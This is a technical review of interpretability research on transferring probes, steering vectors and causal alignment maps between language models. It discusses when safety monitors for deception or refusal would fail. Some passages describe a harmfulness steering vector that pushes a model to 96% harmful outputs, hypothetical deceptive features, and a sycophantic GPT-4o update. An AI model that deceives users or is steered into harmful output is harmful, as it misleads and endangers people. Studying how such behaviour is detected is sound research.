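Chen and colleagues describe transfer as bimodal because the ratio of transferred to native success clusters near 0 and 1. They cap this ratio at 1, which exaggerates some successes. French counts as a perfect transfer mainly because the native vector hardly worked. Romanian also counts as perfect because the transferred vector succeeded in one response out of 163 and the native vector succeeded in none.

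Transfer tended to be worse for languages that are rarer in web text. The maps were fitted to web text by minimising squared error, which gives little weight to directions that seldom vary in that text. Features for deception and other rare behaviours could transfer poorly for the same reason.

Steering for format instructions also transferred weakly. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because the text they used to fit the map lacked the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

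### Semantic and structural features

To find out which features transfer, Chen and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classified an SAE feature as structural if it was active on every version, like a feature for the last comma in a list, and as semantic otherwise, like a feature for food.

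They then estimated each feature's contribution to the next-token prediction by multiplying its activity by its direct effect on the correct token's score. A feature transfers well on this measure if its contributions in the two models are correlated. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use many of their additional dimensions for increasingly specific meanings.

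Refusal and deception are closer to the semantic group, so a map's good average score is weak evidence that it carries either of them. The classification of features as semantic or structural is rough, because a faulty rewrite can make a structural feature look semantic.

### Steering vectors for concepts such as harm and fear

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors for 11 concepts between Llama 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A harmfulness vector from Qwen2 raised Llama 2's share of harmful outputs from 0% to 96%, the same increase that Llama 2's own vector produced. But in their main experiment, they fitted each map on the same texts that defined the concept, which makes success almost automatic.

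Each concept had at most 1,000 pairs of contrasting texts, or 2,000 activations, which a linear map between models at least 3,584 wide can usually fit exactly. If T sends every source activation to the target's activation for the same text, then

T·(mean₁ − mean₀) = target mean₁ − target mean₀

where the subscripts mark the texts with and without the concept. For the seven concepts whose steering vectors are differences of means, the "transferred" vector is therefore the target's own vector, recomputed by a longer route.

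Huang and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem by fitting each map on texts about a concept other than the one being transferred. With these maps, the harmfulness vector produced harmful outputs in 32–94% of cases, depending on the pair of models, compared with 88–98% in the first experiment. This is good evidence for a linear relation that extends beyond one concept. But in Llama 2 and Qwen2, the fear vector changed the average fear score by at most 0.3 points from its unsteered value on a ten-point scale, compared with a rise of 2 to 6 points when the maps were fitted on fear texts.

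In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) reports a stronger result on much larger models. Vitenko built a vector that makes Qwen3-1.7B check its own reasoning less often, then used affine maps to carry it to the 8B, 30B and 235B Qwen3 models. On 400 mathematics questions, the mapped vector shortened the larger models' responses by 30–35%, compared with 30% for the original vector in the 1.7B model. Random vectors sent through the same maps and scaled to the same length made responses slightly longer. Vitenko tuned the steering strength separately for each model, so only the vector's direction transferred.

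Mapping the 8B model's activations to the 1.7B model and back preserved about 58% of their variance, compared with 69% for the 30B model. A map can therefore carry one steering vector successfully while losing much of what the model represents.

### Reading one model's final activation with another's output layer

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, joined pairs of models at the last possible point. A source model processes the text through all its layers, an affine map converts its final activation, and a target model's output layer chooses the next token. The best of their 34 pairs wrote coherent text, which AI judges scored 3.9–4.7 out of 10. The larger models scored about 6.5–7 on their own.

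Among 23 pairs of larger models, text quality correlated strongly (0.90) with how often the two tokenizers split text at the same places. This is probably because a final activation mostly encodes a prediction of the next token, and models with different tokenizers choose from different tokens. The identifiability theorem also assumes a shared vocabulary. But a matching tokenizer was not enough when the source model was small. Mapping Llama-3.2-1B's final activations into Llama-3-8B, which has the same tokenizer, produced text that scored only 1.8.

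Transfer from stronger to weaker models worked better than the reverse on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which guessing would score about 25%.

| Source | Target | Source alone | Target alone | Source through target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-270M | 70% | 22% | 68% |
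| Gemma-3-270M | Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 70% | 21% |

The third row explains most of the asymmetry. Qwen kept nearly all its accuracy when its representations were mapped into the output layer of a tiny model that performs no better than chance, because Qwen had already computed the answer and the output layer only had to produce a letter. In all ten combinations tested, accuracy was between 0 and 14 points below the source model's. The result shows that a map can't add knowledge the source lacks, but it doesn't show that strong models represent concepts in a more transferable way.

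Mapping from Mistral-Nemo to Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.1, but mapping in the other direction scored 1.9. This difference remains unexplained, as the tokenizer overlap was the same and Qwen2.5-14B was a good source for Llama-3-8B.

Gorbett and Jana also fitted maps between earlier layers. Accuracy fell to zero, and they conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers. Their test appears to send the mapped activations straight to the target's output layer, skipping the layers in between. Even the target's own middle-layer activations might fail that test, so the result does not contradict Chen and colleagues' results with stitching, which keeps the later layers.

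### A map in one direction shows containment

Suppose model A represents refusal and harmfulness as (x, y), while model B represents only refusal, as (x, 0). The linear map (x, y) → (x, 0) turns A's activations into B's perfectly, but no map can recover harmfulness from B. A perfect map from A to B therefore shows that every linear probe on B has a counterpart on A, but not that every linear probe on A has one on B.

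*On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) turns this observation into a theory. It defines the rank of an encoder, a function from texts to vectors, as the number of dimensions its outputs span. If an affine map turns encoder A into encoder B exactly, B's rank cannot exceed A's. If their ranks are also equal, an invertible affine map relates the two. One-way maps therefore put encoders in an order, and two encoders are equivalent only when each can be mapped to the other.

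The paper also proves that, when the map is imperfect, the outputs of a linear classifier on B differ from those of its counterpart on A by at most the product of a constant, the size of the classifier's weights, and the map's largest error on any text. This would be a strong guarantee for a safety probe, but no finite test can measure the largest error over all possible texts.

The experiments included 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Some were consistently easier to map to than others, almost regardless of the source model. On three datasets, models of lower rank tended to be easier to map to, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.61.

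The Gemma stitches are consistent with this, since mapping from the larger model to the smaller one raised the loss much less than the reverse. But stitched loss also depends on how well the later layers tolerate errors, so it doesn't measure containment alone. Even when a large model maps well to a small one, the large model may have dangerous features that the small one lacks.

### Controls for an affine transfer

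Successfully transferring a probe supports the readout claim, and successfully transferring a steering vector supports the intervention claim, in each case for the concept and kind of text tested. Ruling out simpler explanations requires several controls.

A random control vector should pass through the same map as the real steering vector and end up the same length, as in Vitenko's experiment. Huang and colleagues instead replaced the map with a random matrix, and the model's answers fell to roughly chance. If they used the same random matrices as in their similarity analysis, the reported sizes imply that the steering vector became about 60 times longer. A vector that long could disrupt the model regardless of its direction.

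The map should also work on concepts and domains not used to fit it. Gorbett and Jana provide a useful test with models that turn each text into a single vector. They trained classifiers on an OpenAI model's vectors and applied them to mapped vectors from a Qwen model.

| Task | OpenAI vectors | Map fitted on the task's texts | Map fitted on Wikipedia and film reviews | Same, plus 128 task examples |
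|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types (TREC) | 96.0% | 95.6% | 58.4% | 83.6% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 99.0% | 98.7% | 66.7% | 95.8% |
| News topics (AG News) | 92.6% | 91.9% | 79.7% | 89.2% |

Gorbett and Jana interpret these results as evidence that the map is largely independent of the task. Accuracy stayed well above chance, and the general map caused no loss for this pair on a fourth task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. But drops of 12 to 37 points on the other three tasks are too large for a safety monitor. Judging by the last column, including some relevant examples in the fitting data could reduce these drops, although that requires knowing in advance which behaviour to look for.

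Fitting the same kind of map between untrained copies of the two models would show how much of the match comes from the tokens alone, which makes it a different kind of baseline. In a transformer with random weights, an activation depends largely on the current token's embedding, and a few thousand common tokens make up most ordinary text. An affine map between models of width 4,096 could match the embeddings of about 4,000 such tokens even if neither model had learned anything. It would also score well on held-out text, because the same tokens appear there.

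## Nonlinear maps and causal tests

An affine map cannot match a concept that one model represents linearly and the other does not. Nonlinear maps remove that limit, but they can also compute the concept themselves, as the map (a, b) → (a, ab) did in the earlier example. Researchers turned to causal tests partly to catch such cases. If a map has really located a concept in a model, changing the concept through the map should change the model's behaviour predictably.

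### Swapping part of an activation

Causal abstraction formalizes this idea. It compares a network with an algorithm, meaning a short list of named variables and rules for computing each one from the others. The network implements the algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network.

The standard change is an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, replaces part of the base activation with the same part of the source activation, and runs the remaining layers. The researcher then sets the matching variable in the algorithm to its value on the source input. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

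Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. The hypothesised algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, then combines them. Let the base input be (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1). Replacing the first variable's base value with its source value changes the algorithm's output to "true". But doing the same with h₁ gives the network h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so it still outputs "false".

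The neurons therefore fail the test, but only because each one mixes p and q. If we first undo the rotation, the two coordinates are p and q. Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. The researcher freezes the network, chooses a layer, and decides how many rotated coordinates each variable gets. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation until swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. The rotation is the alignment map, the function that relates the network's activations to the algorithm's variables.

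Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, written (w = x) = (y = z). The table shows IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight rotated coordinates per variable. Chance IIA is about 0.5.

| Hypothesised algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes both equalities, then compares them | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
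| Computes only the left equality first | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Copies the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

When they searched over groups of neurons instead of rotations, the best score for the first algorithm was only 0.60. Rotation therefore found structure that the search over neurons missed, and it still distinguished between algorithms and between layers. As a control, they ran DAS on untrained networks. IIA stayed at chance in small networks and rose only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input.

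### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a rotation. It only has to be a bijection, so that the researcher can map the altered activation back into the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any bijection is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

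- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, so its ordinary outputs agree with the algorithm's.

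Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail if a language model's output layer is unable to make some tokens the most likely choice, but they cite evidence that this rarely happens in practice.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a model answers prompt 1 truthfully and prompt 2 with a lie, and the hypothesised algorithm has a variable called "deceive" that is off for prompt 1 and on for prompt 2. Let the alignment map send the model's activations for prompts 1 and 2 to (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2) respectively. Either coordinate alone identifies the prompt, so we can read "deceive" from the first coordinate with a lookup table and use the second to record which prompt the model is answering.

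Swapping prompt 2's first coordinate into prompt 1 gives (0.2, 0.1), a combination that neither prompt produces. According to the algorithm, the output should now be a lie in answer to prompt 1. By the third assumption, some activation would make the network produce that lie. Since the map is unrestricted, we can pair that activation with (0.2, 0.1). The swap then has the predicted effect, even if the network uses no common mechanism for the two lies.

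The same construction works for every prompt and every swap, because only countably many activations and combinations arise, while there are uncountably many real numbers to use as codes and uncountably many unused activations for each output. The map therefore stores the correct result of every intervention.

### Learned maps on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network whose depth and width they could vary.

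On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations again did much worse in the third layer than in the first for the two algorithms based on equality. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. This removed the difference between layers that had seemed to show where the network computes the equalities.

IIA for the algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% even with the nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity, since further tests suggested that the hidden layers still encode the first object. A low IIA can therefore result from a weak map or a wrong hypothesis.

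They also fitted maps to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. The most complex map still reached an IIA above 80% for the algorithm with both equalities. Simpler maps did better as training progressed.

Their second task, indirect object identification, used language models. The model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to predict "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB, where the answer is B, or ABBA, where the answer is A.

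Of the fully trained Pythia models tested, the 160 and 410 million parameter models could do the task, but the 31 and 70 million parameter models could not. Yet nonlinear maps gave perfect IIA for untrained models of every size. These results go beyond the theorem, because an untrained model violates the fifth assumption. A plausible explanation is that a random network's activations still carry information about which names appeared where, and a large enough change to those activations still changes which name it predicts, so the map can learn to connect the two.

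Sutter and colleagues then followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including before training |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | High for much of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Reaches perfect alignment later in training |
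| Linear (a rotation) | Rises roughly with the model's own accuracy and is nearly perfect only at the end |

The complexity of the simplest map that works falls as the model learns the task, so it is more informative than the eight-layer map's score, which is no evidence of whether the model has learned the task.

### Two models and one deception variable

Sutter and colleagues study one network at a time, but their theorem also matters for comparisons between models. Suppose a researcher writes down an algorithm with a "deceive" variable and finds an unrestricted alignment map for model A and another for model B, each with an IIA of 100%. Such maps exist for any two models that meet the five assumptions, however different their internals are. Finding them therefore adds nothing to what the models' outputs had already shown, and it doesn't confirm that the models share a deception feature,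 even though the test is causal.

The swap test cannot distinguish deception from error. A rival algorithm could replace the "deceive" variable with a "mistaken" variable, which makes the model sincerely report a false belief. If both algorithms predict the same outputs, the theorem provides perfect maps from each model to each algorithm. Swaps would then appear to confirm both that the models share a tendency to deceive and that they share an honest mistake.

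### Generalisation as a test

The theorem does not guarantee that a researcher can learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs. A map that stores results for known prompts may be wrong about others. In a further experiment on indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and IIA on the test set was low.

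The high scores for untrained models also came from held-out examples, but those examples used names that were also in the map's training data. A researcher studying deception would similarly need to test the map on different subject matter from its training data, because random held-out examples from the same collection would be too easy. For instance, a map fitted on lies about geography could be tested on lies about the contents of a file.

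Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, centre their reply on generalisation. They place the theorem in a line of "triviality arguments" by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that under loose enough definitions, ordinary physical systems implement almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm relative to any class of maps, even an unrestricted one, whereas the usual response is to tighten the definition. They reason that such a map gives perfect control over the network, at least in principle, because every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the right effect.

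However, they argue that some true claims of this kind explain little. Besides understanding a fixed model on a fixed list of inputs, researchers usually want to know what it will do on new inputs, after further training, and on tasks whose boundaries are vague. An explanation that helps with this needs a map that reflects how the system itself works.

Their example is a child who can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child has learned the general algorithm, the ability should carry over to arrows pointing up or down. Failure on arrows would show that the original test measured something narrower. They also cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a language model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

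The dispute is partly about what "implements" means. Geiger, Harding and Icard agree with Sutter and colleagues that a perfect score under an unrestricted map is not enough to explain a model, and they expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the task. A safety monitor needs the stricter standard because it has to work on prompts that nobody has tested.

### Trading complexity against accuracy

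Another reply is to penalise complex maps. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, since a powerful probe can memorise a concept that the model does not use. They proposed measuring how much the probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or preferring probes that allow a short description of the data. Some looked for concepts without using labels. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the debate never settled how complex a probe should be.

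An untrained copy of the model is a practical baseline for nonlinear maps, as it is for affine maps between models. At a given level of map complexity, the difference between the trained and untrained models' scores is more useful than the trained model's score alone.

Even this comparison leaves some doubt, because the linear map's IIA in the Pythia experiment was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy. This suggests that the map had learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read the results as support for linear representations, but say they cannot justify this formally.

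Linear maps can also miss concepts that a model represents nonlinearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by using an activation's direction for each symbol and its size for the symbol's position. As of 2025, they knew of no nonlinear representation of a causal variable found in a pretrained large language model. If such representations are rare, restricting the maps to linear ones misses little. But researchers who use only linear maps will tend to miss them, so their absence from the literature is weak evidence that they are rare.

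### A nonlinear map learned without matching examples

A nonlinear map can still provide evidence if its training does not reveal the answer. For example, vec2vec, which Jha and colleagues published in 2025, translates between text embeddings, the single vectors that some models produce for a whole text. It is trained on two collections of vectors, one from each model, without any information about which vectors correspond.

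It trains networks to map both kinds of embedding into a shared space and out again. The outputs must resemble real embeddings from the target model, and a round trip must return each vector to roughly where it started. The training objective also favours translations that preserve the similarities between texts.

Those requirements alone do not identify the correct translation. If a collection of vectors were perfectly symmetrical, for example, a map could swap its two halves and still meet every requirement. Yet vec2vec's translations were often close to the target model's real embedding of the same text. The method could not have memorised those matches, so it must have found them from structure the two collections share.

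This is good evidence that the embedding models tested share an arrangement of texts, and it supports some claims about what can be read out of them. However, the method favours maps that preserve similarities, so it is far from an unrestricted bijection. Text embeddings are also a favourable case because developers usually train them to place similar texts close together. The result does not show that steering a chat model along a translated direction would have the intended effect.

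### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

Unrestricted maps can pass any causal test, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that returning to linear maps does not fully solve this problem. The team, which includes all four researchers who proved the triviality theorem, found linear maps that join two unrelated directions. One direction distinguishes inputs without causing the behaviour in question, and the other changes the behaviour. Swapping the joined feature, which they call a parasite feature, makes the property that distinguishes the inputs appear to control the behaviour.

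Their main example is deliberately absurd. English verbs agree with the subject's number ("the key is", "the keys are"), not its gender, but the hypothesised algorithm outputs "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman".

We can take a language model that handles verb number correctly and add one neuron that records the subject's gender. No later layer reads this neuron, so the model's outputs don't change. The example below uses invented numbers. In it, g is the gender neuron's value and n is the model's position along its number direction. A negative n produces "is" and a positive n produces "are".

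| Subject | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −1 | is |
| The woman | 1 | −1 | is |

Now let the alignment map be the invertible shear (g, n) → (g, n − g). It sends "the man" to (−1, 0) and "the woman" to (1, −2). If we take "the man" as the base and swap in the first coordinate from "the woman", we get (1, 0). To map this back, we add the first coordinate to the second, which gives g = 1 and n = 1. The model now predicts "are".

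The map caused this change, not the gender neuron. It holds n − g fixed while raising g by two, so n also rises by two. In the opposite direction, swapping "the man" into "the woman" lowers n to −3, and the verb stays singular. Swapping one man for another changes nothing. The interventions therefore make the model behave as if gender controlled the verb.

The difference between probes and steering vectors explains why linear maps allow this. When a researcher swaps the first coordinate after a linear map, the activation changes by

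(r·(h_source − h_base))·w

where r is the first row of the map's matrix and w is the first column of its inverse. The row r acts as a probe and the column w as a steering vector. Linear maps require only that r·w = 1, so the two can point in quite different directions. In the example, r = (1, 0) reads gender alone, while w = (1, 1) changes both gender and number.

A rotation requires r and w to be the same vector, which makes parasites harder to build but still possible. If the gender neuron had values of −3 and 3, a direction halfway between g and n would be enough to build one. Replacing the component of "the man" along this direction with that of "the woman" moves the activation from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the verb becomes plural.

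*Parasite Features* proves general versions of both cases. For linear maps, the two groups of inputs must be far enough apart along the distinguishing direction, relative to the variation within each group. The map can then amplify the difference between groups enough to change the output, while ordinary differences within a group remain too small to change it. Rotations cannot amplify differences, so they need a wider separation. Neither theorem requires the model to use the two directions together.

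### Gender and addition in real models

The researchers looked for such features in Pythia-1b, which had no artificial neuron. Their maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each one rotated the whole activation, then applied an invertible linear map to just two of the rotated coordinates. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, the map let the subject's gender strongly influence the verb's number in new sentences. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

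In another model, GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation multiplied the odds of the target verb by about 13, and the more flexible map multiplied them by about 12. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation multiplied the odds by about 8 and the more flexible map by about 17. Restricting DAS to rotations therefore doesn't reliably prevent it from linking gender to verb number.

The researchers also studied an algorithm that looked plausible, since nobody would seriously propose the gender algorithm. To add 27 and 64, we add 7 and 4, write down 1, and carry 1 into the tens column. The hypothesised algorithm has a variable for whether there is a carry. If a researcher replaces that variable's value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, the answer to 27 + 64 should fall from 91 to 81.

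Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of such sums right, but earlier work using rotations had failed to find the carry variable. The slightly more flexible maps found an apparent match at layer 20. This result alone could have meant that the model represents carrying in a way that rotations miss.

Further tests pointed to a parasite. First, the researchers trained maps to make the carry change the answer by some other amount, from 1 to 9. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time, even though adding 3 because of a carry, for example, is not part of any sensible method of addition. Second, they removed the two-dimensional subspace the map had found. Accuracy on ordinary sums was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and about the same for the model with random subspaces removed. Llama's other components could have compensated for the loss, so this test is suggestive but not decisive.

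In the third test, the researchers moved prompts to many points in the two-dimensional subspace and recorded how the output changed. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while moving along the other changed the answer. The parasitic gender feature had the same layout. For the genuine link between a subject's number and its verb, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, so the same direction could both distinguish the prompts and steer the output.

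The linear map passed its causal test without finding a carry variable in Llama, though Llama may represent one nonlinearly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had encountered a milder version of this problem with rotations. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they found a perfect match for a variable that recorded whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the matching subspace consisted almost entirely of separate representations of the two words.

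Researchers disagree about when such interventions are misleading. Makelov and colleagues described a special case in 2024, in which the distinguishing direction has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that this does not make an intervention wrong, because a genuine feature can lie partly along such a direction. *Parasite Features* objects to an intervention when the two directions are causally unrelated in the model's normal operation. That standard is more relevant, but the paper does not fully define it. It offers two conditions that should usually be sufficient: the properties are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction does not affect how the other controls the output.

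English grammar settles the question for gender and verb number, but it is harder to settle for deception. Suppose one direction in a model distinguishes gullible users from sceptical ones, and another makes its answers false. A linear map could combine them into a convincing "deceive when the user is gullible" feature even if the model has no such feature. But the model might have one, since the two properties could be related in its training data. A high IIA does not distinguish these cases.

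The problem also affects comparisons between models, because model A might use a genuine feature of this kind while model B has only the two separate directions, and both could still pass the same test with linear maps. A researcher could check for this by repeating the addition study's controls in each model, especially the attempt to link the supposed feature to an unrelated output. If the map can make gullibility control the answer's language as easily as the answer's honesty, its success with honesty is weak evidence that the model uses such a feature.

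### Mixing concepts matters more than bending them

Whether a map is linear does not determine whether it is harmless or misleading. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) make this precise. They assume that a researcher has already divided a representation's coordinates into blocks, one for each concept, and ask which changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks.

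The largest such class provably contains every invertible map that acts within each block separately, followed by any compatible reordering of the coordinates. The maps within a block can be arbitrarily nonlinear. The researcher must also update the record of which coordinates belong to which concept.

Even simple maps lose the guarantee if they mix blocks. An example is the earlier shear, (x, y) → (x + 2y, y), where x is refusal and y is harmfulness. In the original coordinates, a researcher can turn refusal off by setting x to zero. After the shear, the same intervention sets the first coordinate to 2y, so the value that means "no refusal" depends on how harmful the request is. Adding a steering vector still works, because the shear maps a fixed displacement to another fixed displacement.

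Zaghw and colleagues use a binary version of this example, in which the new first coordinate records whether the two old ones differ. They also show that a map can mix blocks and still leave one particular abstraction intact. The theorem therefore implies that a researcher needs separate evidence for such a map, not that every such map is misleading.

The map behind the gender example, (g, n) → (g, n − g), mixes blocks in this way. If we knew in advance that g and n belonged to separate concepts, we could reject the map without running a causal test. In a small experiment with synthetic data, Zaghw and colleagues successfully transferred interventions between separately trained autoencoders by fitting a map for each block. The concepts in language models are not already divided into known blocks, so a researcher would first have to establish which coordinates represent deception in each model.

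## Model diffing: which features count as shared

Model diffing looks for differences between the internals of two models. Researchers mostly use it to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat model. The aim is to audit a new model by examining only what changed, as programmers do when they review software. A diff might reveal unexpected behaviours that ordinary evaluations don't test for. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that a diff could have flagged the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release.

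Model diffing sorts features into those the models share and those only one model has. How it sorts them depends on which maps between the models the method allows.

### A feature that is exclusive under the identity and shared under a rotation

Suppose a base model represents harmfulness along (1, 0) and refusal along (0, 1). Harmfulness is active only on tokens in the request and refusal only on tokens in the reply, so they are never active on the same token. After fine-tuning, harmfulness lies along (0, 1) and refusal along (−1, 0).

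Under the identity map, we look for the fine-tuned model's directions in the base model's activations. On a harmful request, the base activation is (1, 0), which has no component along the fine-tuned model's direction for harmful requests, (0, 1). On a refusal, the base activation is (0, 1), which has no component along the fine-tuned model's refusal direction, (−1, 0). The diff therefore lists both features as exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

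If we rotate the base activations by 90 degrees, (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and (0, 1) becomes (−1, 0). Both features then match exactly, so they count as shared. Matching only one would not show this, because any single direction can be rotated onto any other. If the fine-tuned model had represented both concepts along (0, 1), no rotation would have matched both.

Each answer has a different use. An operator who wants to keep using the base model's harmfulness probe needs the identity result, because the old probe has stopped working. A researcher who wants to know whether fine-tuning created a new concept should allow the rotation.

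### Why the identity is the default after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so both models begin with the same coordinates. It also usually involves far less training than the base model received, so the coordinates have little opportunity to move. Some methods build on this. For example, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) takes an SAE trained on the original model and fine-tunes its dictionary to follow how the features change.

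Subliminal learning provides indirect evidence that common coordinates matter. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard outputs containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student may then name cats as its favourite animal more often. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between independently initialised models.

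Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant vector, which changes what the teacher says about cats and, slightly, which numbers it writes. On their account, a student can imitate the numbers by learning the same vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In their experiments, the shift in the student's activations became closely aligned with the teacher's vector during training. Removing that vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect.

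The same quirks in the numbers need not correspond to the direction for cats in a model with different coordinates. Blank and colleagues found that steering a model with its own trait vector made its number lists easier to predict, but steering OLMo with its own vectors made Qwen's lists harder to predict. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar limit for the skill of counting letters. A Qwen student improved after training on unrelated answers from a Qwen teacher with that skill. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

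*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that this claim is too strong. They trained many students and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student share | Pythia: students above all controls | Pythia: median gain among them | OLMo: students above all controls | OLMo: median gain among them |
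|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same trained model) | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Training data only | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

(For Pythia, "training data" means the order of the data, and for OLMo it means the collection of texts.)

Transfer was much stronger within a single trained model than in any other case. In OLMo, sharing only the starting weights was no better than sharing neither property. This fits the idea that coordinates need to match at the end of pretraining, and that a common starting point does not guarantee they will.

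However, not all of the effect needs such a close match. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws with the same overall frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the preference, and OLMo students 5–36%. Subliminal learning therefore supports the identity map as a default for a model and its fine-tuned version, but does not measure how well the identity map fits a particular pair.

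### How a crosscoder matches features

The main tool for model diffing is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It is an SAE trained on two models at once. Both models' activations for the same token produce a single sparse code f:

f = ReLU(E_A·h_A + E_B·h_B + e)

The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's activation from that code, using a separate dictionary for each model:

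h_A ≈ b_A + Σ f_j·d_j^A and h_B ≈ b_B + Σ f_j·d_j^B

In the original version, training minimises the two squared reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

λ·Σ f_j·(‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖)

Each feature j has two dictionary vectors. If both are sizeable, the feature helps to rebuild both models' activations and counts as shared. If one is close to zero, the feature counts as exclusive to the other model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the relative norm

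r_j = ½·(1 + (‖d_j^B‖ − ‖d_j^A‖) / max(‖d_j^A‖, ‖d_j^B‖))

where A is the base model and B the chat model. They call a feature base-only if r is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9.

Under this definition, a feature can count as shared even if its two vectors point in different directions. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a million features, they found four to five thousand features exclusive to each model. The two vectors of a shared feature nearly always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand features the match was very poor or even negative. In the example above, a crosscoder could represent harmfulness with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Harmfulness would then count as shared, although it is exclusive under the identity map.

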